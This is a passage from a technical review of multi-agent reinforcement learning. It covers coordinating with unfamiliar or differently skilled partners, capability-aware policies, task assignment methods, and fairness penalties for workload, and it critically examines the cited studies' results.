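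A new partner may also lead an agent into situations it has never seen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob sees the bulb and has to name the animal. Whether the number is odd or even depends only on the animal, whichever button Alice presses, so the players have no code to agree on. Yet a Bob trained with an Alice who always used the same buttons failed with other partners, while a Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

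The researchers tested whether this also explains failures in Overcooked. They had ten separately trained agents play with one another, saved every tenth state, and used these states as starting points for further self-play. The agents never trained with one another. The table compares scores with and without the extra starting points in the three kitchens where agents had struggled with unfamiliar partners.

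| Kitchen | Standard: own partner | Standard: new partner | Extra starts: own partner | Extra starts: new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The loss almost vanished in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, so needing a partner for every dish does not necessarily make an agent depend on one particular partner. A considerable loss remained in the other two kitchens. The method also used states from games with the same agents it later tested, which gave each agent indirect information about its future partners. Its success does not extend to tasks where partners have to agree on something new as they play. Gessler and colleagues built several such kitchens and found that familiarity with more states was not enough.

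Varying an agent's surroundings also exposes it to more situations. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues trained a single policy by self-play in a huge variety of computer-generated kitchens. In a simpler test, two agents had to move to different goal squares. Agents trained by self-play on one layout did badly with new partners, because each pair had its own convention about who went where. FCP agents did better with new partners but failed when the layout changed slightly. Agents trained on many layouts earned a normalised score of 0.931 with new partners on a layout they had never seen, close to the 0.955 that a perfectly adaptive agent would earn.

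Varying the surroundings is not always a substitute for varying the partners, however. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested a game in which two agents have to meet at either of two goals. Policies trained by self-play on many layouts coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. To vary both, the researchers trained a set of partners on many layouts, saved early, middle and late checkpoints, and trained a new agent with all these checkpoints. When both the partner and the layout were new, this agent scored about twice as much as one trained on varied layouts alone.

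The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move. Removing this extra task clearly lowered its cross-play scores. In Overcooked, the full method scored higher than all its rivals with 73 human players in two kitchens it had not trained in. The agent's internal representation also came to reflect its partner's competence, so an agent can learn something about a partner by watching it, although all these partners could do the same things.

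### A new partner in a team with unequal skills

HeMAC, the benchmark with drones and observer aircraft, is a better test for unequal teams. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* used it to compare two ways of training a team of two drones and two observers. In the plain version, each agent learned with IPPO alongside the same three teammates. In the other, called rotation policy training, each agent had three policies, each trained with a different learning algorithm, and used one at random in each episode. Each policy trained for 3 million steps, so rotation took 9 million in all. In the test, a policy trained with a fourth algorithm replaced one of the agents.

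| Training | Reward, familiar team | Reward, one new partner |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO, separate networks | 125 ± 142 | 129 ± 154 |
| Rotating partners | 153 ± 157 | 175 ± 180 |
| One network per type of agent | −4 ± 25 | 6 ± 36 |

The plain IPPO team did no worse with a newcomer, although its members had never practised with a changing team. Rotation scored higher, but the paper does not count the lead as significant because the spreads overlap. That argument is weak because, if the spreads describe single episodes, a lead of 45 points would exceed two standard errors after about 110 episodes per method, and the paper does not report how many episodes it tested. The results show that plain IPPO can work with this newcomer, but they do not rule out a benefit from rotation.

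The paper's explanation is that teammates that are still learning are a "moving target" (non-stationarity), so no agent can come to rely on a fixed habit in the others. No experiment tested this. The same explanation should apply in other games, yet IPPO agents formed incompatible conventions in the game with two goal squares. However, both agents in that game used the same policy, while each agent in HeMAC had its own.

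Unequal skill may offer a better explanation. In HeMAC, an agent's abilities largely determine its role, so a new drone will chase targets whichever algorithm trained it. Two identical agents with two goal squares have to settle their roles by convention, and a newcomer may not share that convention. If this is right, unequal skill makes a team more vulnerable to losing a member but less vulnerable to a replacement with the same skills and different habits. The test was also fairly mild, since three of the four agents stayed the same and no newcomer had different abilities from the agent it replaced.

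### When a partner has new skills

An agent identifier is little help when a new teammate has different skills. Suppose a fast and a slow robot have learned "robot 1 takes the far parcel" because robot 1 was the fast one. If robot 2 is the faster one in the next team, this rule sends the slow robot on the long trip. If a third robot joins, the network has not been trained on its number. The rule "the faster robot takes the far parcel" works in all these cases, but the policy needs the robots' speeds as input. Policies that take agents' capabilities as input are called capability-conditioned.

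*Generalization of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Policies via Awareness and Communication of Capabilities* (Howell, Rudolph and colleagues, 2024) compared policies that receive each robot's identifier with policies that receive a list of numbers describing its skills. All robots in a team shared one neural network. In one task, robots with different capacities for timber and concrete had to deliver a set amount of each. In the other, robots with different sensing ranges had to form a connected network that covered as much ground as possible. The researchers trained each policy on five teams of four robots and switched teams every ten episodes.

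On the training teams, policies with identifiers generally worked about as well as policies with skill inputs. When the researchers mixed the same robots into 100 new teams of three, four or five, the policies with skill inputs did better in both tasks. These policies also worked with entirely new robots, on which the researchers could not test identifiers, and with teams of up to 15 in the transport task.

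Having robots also tell one another their skills helped in one task and hurt in another. In the sensor network, a robot has to know its neighbours' ranges to choose its distance from them, and the policies that communicated skills did best. In the transport task, each robot could see how much material was still missing, so it needed to know only its own capacity, and communicating skills made deliveries slower. Howell and colleagues point out that they tested only new values of one or two known skills, not new kinds of skill, and that every robot could communicate with every other.

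Adding skills to the input still leaves one fixed set of weights for all robots. In *CASH*, short for capability-aware shared hypernetworks (Fu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a shared encoder first summarises what a robot has observed. A hypernetwork then uses the robot's skills, its teammates' skills and its current observation to generate the weights of the final layers, which choose the action. A fast robot and a slow robot can therefore respond differently to the same view while both benefit from the same training.

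The researchers compared CASH with a network that received the robots' skills as ordinary inputs and another that had to infer them from experience. Three robots with different speeds and water tanks had to put out two fires, and four robots with different carrying capacities had to mine two resources. Some skills in the test were outside the training range. DAgger, the third training method in the table, learns by imitating examples.

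| Task and training method | Training teams: skills as input | Training teams: CASH | New teams: no skills | New teams: skills as input | New teams: CASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires, QMIX | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Fires, MAPPO | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Fires, DAgger | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Mining, QMIX | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Mining, MAPPO | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
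| Mining, DAgger | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

CASH had the highest success rate with new teams in every row of the table. Its lead is clear with DAgger. With QMIX and MAPPO, which ran ten times each, only the 25-point lead in the second row exceeds two standard errors. The more consistent result is that both networks with skill inputs beat the one without them. Success with training teams is a poor predictor of success with new teams. In the first row, the network that took skills as ordinary inputs had a success rate of 0.97 with training teams and 0.56 with new ones.

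CASH was also tested with a robot that partly failed. In a simulated transport task, one randomly chosen robot lost 75% of its speed halfway through an episode. In a hunting task with two robots for sensing prey and two for capturing it, one robot lost 75% of its range. The policies received the robot's new speed or range but no further training.

| Task | Policy | Reward, no failure | Reward, one robot impaired |
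|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Skills as input | 12.9 | 9.8 |
| Transport | CASH | 14.8 | 11.7 |
| Hunting | Skills as input | 61.1 | 51.1 |
| Hunting | CASH | 89.2 | 69.9 |

The paper concludes that CASH adapts better to such changes, but it was already ahead before the failure. In the transport task, both policies lost 3.1 points. In the hunting task, CASH lost 22% of its reward and the simpler network lost 16%. CASH was still the better choice after the failure, but these results do not show that it handled the failure better. No robot in the tests lost all of its skill. CASH also assumes that messages between robots always arrive. Like the earlier method, it cannot take in a kind of skill missing from its training.

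### Hundreds of bodies, one policy

*One Policy, Many Bodies* (Cao, An and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to simulated humanoids that carry a table together. The training set had 320 bodies, 1.64 to 1.84 metres tall and weighing 46 to 80 kilograms, with 18 to 28 movable joint axes. A common skeleton translates the policy's commands into movements for each body. Every agent receives a description of its own body and its teammates' bodies, including limb proportions, strength, joint stiffness and missing joints.

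Training began with teams of two to four identical bodies. After 9,250 rounds, the researchers added mixed teams, which made up 70% of the simulations for another 2,600 rounds. When they trained on mostly mixed teams from the start, the reward matched that of the full schedule for about 4,000 rounds, then levelled off at around half of what the full schedule reached. In this task, the episode ends for everyone when one agent falls, so a team with one unstable body rarely gets to practise the later steps. The result is further evidence that unequal teams can be slower to train even when they are capable of the task, although it comes from one run of each schedule.

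In the tests, every member of a team had a different body. A trial counted as a success if the team set the table down within 10 centimetres of the target and nobody fell. The results table gives success rates in per cent. Its last two columns show the policy before it trained with mixed teams, and TeamHOI, an earlier method that the researchers retrained on the same bodies without body descriptions.

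| Agents | Full method, known bodies | Full method, new bodies | Before mixed training, new bodies | TeamHOI, new bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 95.6 | 87.3 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| 8 | 87.8 | 80.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

New bodies hardly affected success in teams of two or four. In teams of eight, which were larger than any in training, they lowered it by almost 8 points. With sixteen agents, success fell to about 50% whether or not the bodies were new. Training with mixed teams raised success with new bodies by 6 to 8 points, though some of this gain could come from the extra training time.

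Removing parts of the input shows how much the descriptions contribute. With known bodies, the full method succeeded 93.0% of the time, averaged over the three team sizes. The rate was 89.4% without descriptions of teammates, 84.0% when an identifier replaced all descriptions, and 80.5% with neither descriptions nor an identifier. The gap between 93.0% and 80.5% probably overstates the descriptions' value, because TeamHOI reached 88.3% without them. Incorrect descriptions did more harm than missing ones. Success dropped to 71.2% when each agent received a teammate's description in place of its own. Moderate random errors in the descriptions' numbers had little effect.

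Training on more bodies raised the success rate with new bodies from 78.0% with 20 training bodies to 89.8% with 320, but using 640 brought no further gain within the same training time.

Because the policy takes the current list of teammates as input at every step, the team can also change during a task. In one demonstration, a fourth agent joined three that were already carrying a table. In another, one of five carriers let go and walked away, and the other four finished the job. These two examples do not establish a success rate. The departing agent also left in an orderly way, whereas in the main tests a single fall counted as failure for the whole team.

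All the agents in a team did the same kind of work, so the experiment does not cover a newcomer that is the only one able to do a necessary step. The agents also all ran the same policy, as did the robots in the two earlier studies. These methods therefore deal with new skills in a partner whose behaviour comes from the same training. A newcomer from another manufacturer would probably also behave in new ways, which the Overcooked methods deal with in partners that have the same skills.

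### Coordinating after training

All the methods so far try to prepare agents in advance for whatever they may meet. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this cannot be enough when conditions change in ways no single agent can see. A warehouse operator may know that a corridor has become blocked or that priorities have shifted, but agents with decentralised execution have no way to receive that information. The paper calls this the "recoverability gap" and proposes a coordinator that monitors the whole team and occasionally sends each agent a role or a goal. Between these signals, the agents choose their own actions as usual.

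The argument rests on a small example in which several identical agents each choose one of an equal number of lanes. An agent alone in its lane adds 1 point to the team's score, and each agent in a shared lane subtracts c points. With four agents choosing at random, each has a lane to itself with probability 0.75³ = 0.42. If c = 1, the team's expected score is 4 × (0.42 − 0.58), or about −0.6, whereas the team scores 4 if a coordinator assigns each agent its own lane. Giving the agents identifiers would solve this version just as well, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

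The correct assignment therefore changes every 25 steps, and only the coordinator can observe the changes, so a fixed role soon becomes wrong. How quickly the team recovers depends on how often the coordinator sends signals, and if it signals less often than every 25 steps, it misses some changes altogether. This shows that a signal is valuable when it carries information the agents lack, and the game is designed so that it does. The result is weaker evidence about real teams, whose members may detect some changes themselves. The agents in the example also have equal skills, and none fails or leaves.

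A coordinator could help with each of the three demands, for instance by reassigning a failed agent's step to the second agent that can do it, but it can also fail. If it fails with probability 0.1 and the agents cannot work without it, even the fully flexible team of three gets stuck with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.101, compared with 0.001 without a coordinator. In the proposal, agents that lose contact keep following their last instruction. In the lane game, teams that received signals less often lost a smaller share of their reward when the coordinator disappeared, but they had also responded more slowly to changes while it was working.

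The proposal is meant for centrally monitored teams with a common goal, such as warehouse robots. Lee and colleagues consider ordinary decentralised execution appropriate when agents hardly affect one another or communication is unreliable. They exclude cases such as self-driving cars, where each agent plans for itself.

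## Assigning tasks according to capability

A coordinator that always gives a job to the most skilled agent can slow the team down. Suppose robot A needs 2 minutes for one job and 3 for another, while robot B needs 6 and 4. A is faster at both, but would need 5 minutes to do them one after the other. If A does the first job while B does the second, the team finishes in 4 minutes. If they swap jobs, the team takes 6.

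B should take the second job because it needs only a third more time than A for that one, but three times as long for the first. Splitting the jobs uses more working time in total, 6 minutes instead of 5, so a team that wants to save battery charge and has no deadline should still let A do both jobs.

### Computing the best assignment

There are n! ways to give n agents one job each, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 agents. The Hungarian method, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the assignment with the lowest total time without trying them all. Subtracting the same amount from all of one agent's times lowers every assignment's total by that amount, so the ranking stays the same. Suppose A's times for two jobs are 2 and 3, and B's are 6 and 4. Subtracting 2 from A's times and 4 from B's leaves A with 0 and 1, and B with 2 and 0. No total can now be below zero, so giving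 A the first job and B the second, for a total of zero, is optimal. In larger problems, the method adjusts the times by agent and by job until each agent can take a different job with an adjusted time of zero. The number of steps grows roughly with n³.

To finish as early as possible instead, a planner can guess a deadline, discard every pairing that takes longer, and check whether the remaining pairings still give each agent a job. A deadline of 4 minutes removes only B's first job, and each agent can still be given one. A deadline of 3 minutes leaves B with no job it can finish in time.

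These methods assume one job per agent and one agent per job. If agents may do several jobs each, finding the schedule that finishes earliest is NP-hard even for two identical robots, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Assigning jobs that need several agents at once is also NP-hard in general, and it requires far more information. The planner has to rate groups instead of individuals, because a group's performance may not follow from its members' separate skills, and 20 agents can form more than a million groups. Putting an agent in the best group for one job can also rule out the best groups for several others.

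### Penalising uneven work and poor matches

In FairSkillMARL, which Ekpo and colleagues developed along with their hospital simulation, the agents learn who does what without a planner. The team loses reward if its members share the work unevenly or leave subtasks to less skilled agents.

The measure of uneven work is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If agent i does xᵢ subtasks and the average is x̄, then

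L₁ = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

The measure of poor matching compares the skill of the agents that did the subtasks with the best skill available:

L₂ = 1 − (total skill of the agents that did the subtasks) / (total skill if the best agent had done each one).

The penalty L₃ = αL₁ + (1 − α)L₂ combines L₁ and L₂ using a weight α between 0 and 1. The training reward becomes r = R − λL₃, where R is the usual team reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

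Suppose three agents share six subtasks, and one agent is the best at four of them while each of the others is the best at one. If each subtask goes to the agent best at it, the loads are 4, 1 and 1. The differences between agents, counting each pair in both orders, add up to 12, so L₁ = 12/(2 × 9 × 2) = 1/3, and L₂ = 0. To equalise the loads, the busy agent can pass one subtask to each teammate. If the teammates have a third of its skill at those subtasks, L₁ falls to 0, but the total skill falls from 6 to 4⅔, so L₂ = 2/9.

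| Division of work | L₁ | L₂ | L₃ at α = 0.2 | L₃ at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent does each subtask (4, 1, 1) | 0.333 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.233 |
| Equal loads (2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0.222 | 0.178 | 0.067 |

The two penalties are equal when α/3 = (1 − α) × 2/9, which gives α = 0.4. The objective favours skill when α is below 0.4 and equal loads when α is above 0.4.

Neither term measures how soon the team finishes. If we take skill to be speed, robot A's skills are 1/2 and 1/3, and robot B's are 1/6 and 1/4. When A does both jobs, L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is zero. In the fastest division, where each robot does one job, L₁ is zero and L₂ is 0.1. The combined penalty is therefore lower for the fastest division whenever α exceeds 1/6, but only because L₁ counts jobs rather than working time. One job each scores as perfectly fair, although B works for twice as long as A.

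### Low success and a mislabelled setting

Ekpo and colleagues compared FairSkillMARL with the Fair-Efficient Network (FEN), a method from 2019. In the original version of FEN, each agent has a controller that switches between working efficiently and working fairly. In the hospital experiments, FEN penalised agents whose share of the work differed from the team's average, without taking skill into account. The table gives success rates after 1 million training steps, averaged over four runs. The first three rows are for specialised teams, and the last is from a separate experiment on the longer task.

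| Experiment | α = 0 | α = 0.7 | FEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.05 |
| Moderate penalty (λ = 1) | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.18 |
| Strong penalty (λ = 4) | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.11 ± 0.08 | 0.43 ± 0.44 |
| Longer task (λ = 1) | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.15 ± 0.10 |

Most of these teams failed about nine times in ten. Teams without a penalty did no better, so the penalty was not the cause. It matters little how fairly agents share work they seldom finish, and they might divide it quite differently once they had learned the task.

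The runs without a penalty also show roughly how much the results vary by chance. At λ = 0, the value of α has no effect, so the first two columns describe the same method. Yet the average shares of work done by the busiest and least busy agents differed by 6 percentage points in one set of runs and 19 in the other. Many of the differences that Ekpo and colleagues interpret are no larger than the discrepancy between these two sets.

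In its best result, FEN beat FairSkillMARL, which takes skill into account, by more than 30 points and also shared the work more evenly. But FEN's runs varied widely, with a spread of 0.44 around an average of 0.43. Two runs at 81% and two at 5% would produce those figures. The lead over FairSkillMARL is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

The tables also label α = 0 "workload", although in the formula this setting removes the workload term and leaves only skill matching. Ekpo and colleagues' explanation of α and their measurements both agree with the formula. In the experiment on the longer task, the Gini index fell from 0.42 at α = 0 to 0.39 at 0.5, 0.33 at 0.7 and 0.32 at 1, as expected if a higher α puts more weight on equal loads.

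The label affects the main conclusion that adding skill to the objective beats pure workload balancing, with a success rate of 0.13 against 0.06 (p = 0.02). By the formula, the 0.06 is the result for pure skill matching (α = 0). Workload balancing alone (α = 1) reached 0.05 ± 0.02, so the mixed objective still did better than either extreme in that experiment. In the specialised teams with the same λ, however, α = 0.7 did slightly worse than α = 0.

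In equally skilled teams, success rose from 0.12 at α = 0 to 0.25 at α = 0.7. Any real effect must have come from the workload term, because every agent in such a team is the best available and L₂ is always zero. Ekpo and colleagues instead take the rise as a sign that including skill levels matters even for these teams. The tables do not report L₂ for any team, so they do not show whether FairSkillMARL improved the matching of agents to subtasks.

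Ekpo and colleagues found that teams trained with MAPPO shared the work evenly without any penalty, while teams trained with IQL and VDN shared it very unevenly. But MAPPO hardly learned the tasks that had no fatigue, and when all agents achieve little, their contributions can easily be similar.

### Setting a minimum level of balance

A designer who picks λ cannot tell in advance how evenly the agents will share the work. In AdaFair-MARL (called Fair-GNE in an earlier version of the paper), Ekpo and colleagues instead set a minimum level of balance, τ, and let the algorithm find the λ needed to reach it. After each round of training, the algorithm raises λ if the balance was below τ and lowers it otherwise, keeping λ between 0 and 20.

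They measured balance with Jain's index, F = (Σwᵢ)²/(nΣwᵢ²), where wᵢ is the number of subtasks agent i has completed. The index equals 1 when all loads are equal and 1/n when one agent does everything. Loads of 4, 1 and 1 give 0.67, while loads of 3, 2 and 1 give 0.86, so a threshold of 0.75 rules out the first division and allows the second.

| Method | Success rate | Jain's index | Episodes that met τ |
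|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no penalty | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | – |
| QMIX, λ = 10 | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.14 | – |
| QMIX, λ = 30 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.47 ± 0.12 | – |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.55 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.28 | 1.00 |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.65 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 1.00 |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.75 | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 0.67 ± 0.24 | 0.99 |
| AdaFair-MARL, τ = 0.85 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.93 ± 0.15 | 0.99 |

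These teams finished the task far more often than those in the FairSkillMARL experiments. Every team with a fairness incentive also succeeded more often than plain QMIX, so sharing the work did not reduce success and may have increased it. The success rate was highest with the loosest threshold. It was 7 points lower with the strictest one, which divided the work much more evenly.

The balance figures are less trustworthy. If 99% of episodes had reached an index of 0.75, the average would be at least 0.74, but the table gives 0.67. Plain QMIX's average of 0.33 is the lowest value possible with three agents, so every episode should have that value. The reported spread of 0.10 makes sense only if some episodes were recorded below the minimum, for instance as zero when no agent completed anything.

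At τ = 0.85, λ reached its upper limit of 20 in every run, although the agents supposedly met the threshold almost every time. This may be because the algorithm checks the threshold using the index's average over the whole episode. After the first completed subtask the loads are 1, 0 and 0, so early steps count as violations even if the agents end up sharing the work equally.

The old name refers to the generalized Nash equilibrium. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. In a generalized one, the agents also share a constraint, so one agent's choices limit what the others may do. For example, once an agent has done four of six subtasks, its two teammates cannot bring Jain's index up to 0.75.

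Such problems often have many equilibria. The usual choice is one in which every agent has the same "shadow price", the amount it would gain if the constraint were slightly looser. AdaFair-MARL similarly applies a single λ to the whole team. Supporters of equal prices consider them fair because indistinguishable agents are treated alike. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) disputes this and argues for choosing an equilibrium by an explicit fairness criterion. The case for equal prices is weaker still in a team with unequal skills, because a planner can tell its members apart. AdaFair-MARL's measure of how fairly work is divided does not account for skill, which Ekpo and colleagues leave to future research.

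### Finding out who is overloaded

A single index also does not show which agent has too much to do. Loads of 4, 1 and 1 have the same Gini index (1/3) and the same Jain's index (2/3) as loads of 3, 3 and 0. The first team has one overworked member and the second has one idle member, so a coordinator would need to respond differently to each.

*Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each agent's deviation from the average load separately and counting only the part that exceeds a tolerance. If the tolerance is half the average of 2, loads between 1 and 3 are acceptable. The agent with four subtasks in the first team and the idle agent in the second each fall outside this range by 1, and no other agent does. A summary score then measures how much of this excess would have to move between agents to make it equal across the team.

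The two teams have different individual records but the same summary score, 2/3, because the score doesn't reflect whether an agent has too much or too little. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest splitting it into two parts. The score is also always zero for a team of two, even if one agent does all the work, because both agents are equally far from the average.

The hospital results show why the individual records are useful. In the equally skilled team with α = 0, the average Gini index was 0.40, but the three agents' average shares of the work were 34%, 39% and 27%, which give an index of only 0.08. The work must have been uneven within episodes, with different agents overloaded in different episodes or training runs. With FEN, the same team had a lower average index of 0.34, which by itself would make FEN the fairer method, but one agent did just 4% of the work overall.

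Nguyen and colleagues designed their measure for agents that are equally entitled to the same outcome. In a team with unequal skills, someone must still decide whether "equal" means the same number of subtasks, the same working time or the same effort.

### Learning who does what

Some methods have agents learn how to divide the work, rather than only influencing the division through penalties. Early in training, RODE (2020) groups actions by their effects on the environment. Every few steps, each agent picks a group as its role and chooses only among the actions in it. With nine actions in three equal groups, three agents that have picked their roles face 27 joint actions instead of 729, which makes exploration easier. LDSA (2022) learns a numerical description of each subtask and matches it with a summary of what an agent has recently seen and done. Agents working on the same subtask then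 use similar policies.

Both methods can in principle give unequal agents different work, but neither starts from a list of skills. RODE's groups are the same for the whole team, so they do not show which agents perform an action well or badly. The agents have to discover these differences while choosing roles. Ekpo and colleagues mention both methods but did not try them in the hospital, where they would have been an obvious comparison.

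Designers sometimes have roles in mind before training begins. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, points out that agents are not guaranteed to settle on those roles, and proposes diagnostics for comparing intended roles with learned ones. Agents may find a better division of work than the designer did, so a mismatch is not necessarily a fault. But it matters if someone later replaces an agent based on its intended role when a different agent has been doing that work.

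Agents may also specialise without any method for assigning roles, as Radke and colleagues saw in small teams that shared their rewards. Specialisation can leave some agents benefiting much more than others, a "leader-follower" pattern that *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) attributes to training that maximises only the total reward. The paper's method builds on α-fairness, a standard family of objectives. Its parameter α is unrelated to the one in FairSkillMARL. At α = 0 the objective is the sum of the agents' rewards, at α = 1 it is equivalent to their product, and for very large α only the worst-off agent's reward counts. For two agents, rewards of 5 and 1 are therefore better than 2.4 and 2.4 at α = 0 (a sum of 6 against 4.8), but worse at α = 1 (a product of 5 against 5.76). The method requires each agent to have its own reward, so it does not apply directly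 to a team that shares one.

The same paper criticises many fairness methods, including some that alter the reward, for breaking the assumption that the rules of the game stay fixed. In the hospital, for example, the penalty depends on how many subtasks each agent has already done, but none of an agent's 58 inputs contains that number. The same action in what looks like the same situation can therefore earn different rewards. The agents' networks have some memory, which could help them keep track of their own work, but they may not observe everything their teammates do. In AdaFair-MARL, λ also changes during training, so rewards would still shift even for an agent that kept perfect count. Adding the workloads to the inputs would be a simple way to supply the missing information.

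### When skills are unknown or change

The Hungarian method and FairSkillMARL both require information about how good each agent is at each job. Often nobody has this information, and the team has to find out by trying. A coordinator needs about 40 attempts from each agent to tell one that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time, if the gap between them must be two standard errors.

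Giving every job to the agent with the best record so far is risky, because an agent that starts badly never gets another chance. Statisticians study the trade-off between using the best-looking agent and testing the others as the multi-armed bandit problem. A common solution adds a bonus for uncertainty to each agent's estimated success rate, such as √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of attempts and n is the number by that agent. If A has succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts and B in 2 of 5, A scores 0.60 + 0.31 = 0.91 and B scores 0.40 + 1.36 = 1.76. B gets the next job despite its worse record, because five attempts are too few to estimate its success rate well. As B makes more attempts, its bonus shrinks and its score depends more on its record. In a hospital, trying out an unproven agent could harm a patient, so these tests should be done in simulation or under supervision.

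Team results make it harder to estimate each agent's skill, because a failure does not show whose skill was lacking. If two agents only ever work with each other, nobody can tell which is better. Changing partners can solve this. Suppose a job has two steps, each done by a different agent, and both steps must succeed. Agents A and B succeed together 72% of the time, A and C 54%, and B and C 48%. If each agent's success rate is the same for either step and does not depend on its partner, A's rate squared is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. A therefore succeeds 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%.

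Skills can also change, for example as a battery ages or when a developer replaces an agent's model, so estimates of them have to give recent results more weight. One way is to move the estimate a fraction η of the distance towards each new result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose an agent's true success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.3, while a teammate succeeds 60% of the time. With η = 0.1, the agent's estimate drops below the teammate's after about 7 attempts on average. With η = 0.02, this takes about 35. But the faster estimate is noisier. Its standard deviation before the change is 0.07, compared with 0.03 for the slower one, so it is more likely to fall below the teammate's by chance. Under either setting, an agent that stops getting jobs cannot show that it has recovered unless the coordinator occasionally tests it.

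A team can know its members' skills and still ignore them. In Pappu and colleagues' study, teams of language models knew which member was the expert but compromised with it instead of deferring to it. A coordinator that assigns the job to the expert avoids this discussion. Assigning the right roles can matter as much as having the right members. In ALEM, the same three models earned more coordination reward after swapping roles.

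### Overworked experts and untrained substitutes

An expert may also perform worse as it is given more work. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents batches of clinical tasks, such as finding information and calculating doses. A single agent that handled the whole batch answered 73.1% correctly with 5 tasks and 16.6% with 80. When a coordinator gave each task to a separate worker, accuracy fell less, from 90.6% to 65.3%. The experiment did not compare experts with novices, but it suggests that assuming an agent's skill is fixed can be badly wrong under heavy load.

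An invented example shows how this changes the best assignment. An expert and a less skilled teammate share six tasks. The teammate gets each task right with probability 0.6, and the expert with probability 0.95 − 0.05k if it takes k tasks. Even with all six, the expert is more accurate than the teammate, at 0.65 per task. But the team then gets only 3.9 tasks right on average, compared with 4.2 if the expert takes three or four and the teammate takes the rest. A planner that only ranked the two agents by skill would overload the expert, because each extra task lowers the expert's accuracy on all the others.

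Passing work to less skilled agents also teaches them to do it. Having a second capable agent for each step makes a team much less likely to get stuck when one fails, but only if that agent has practised. FairSkillMARL does not reward this practice. If three specialists each do two subtasks in their own speciality, L₁ and L₂ are both zero, the best possible score, although no agent has ever tried a teammate's job. L₂ even penalises practice, because the learner takes a subtask from a more skilled agent. A designer who wants substitutes would have to reward coverage separately, for example by requiring that at least two agents have recently completed each kind of subtask.

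Practicing a teammate's job can take little time compared with the time lost to a breakdown. If robots A and B swap jobs in every tenth round, the average round takes 4.2 minutes instead of 4. Suppose that with this practice B can do both jobs alone in 10 minutes when A is out of service, and that without it the round fails, which counts as 30 minutes. The swaps then save time overall if A is missing in more than about 1% of rounds. If rounds only have to finish within 6 minutes, the swaps do no harm, because even the slowest assignment that gives each robot one job meets that deadline.
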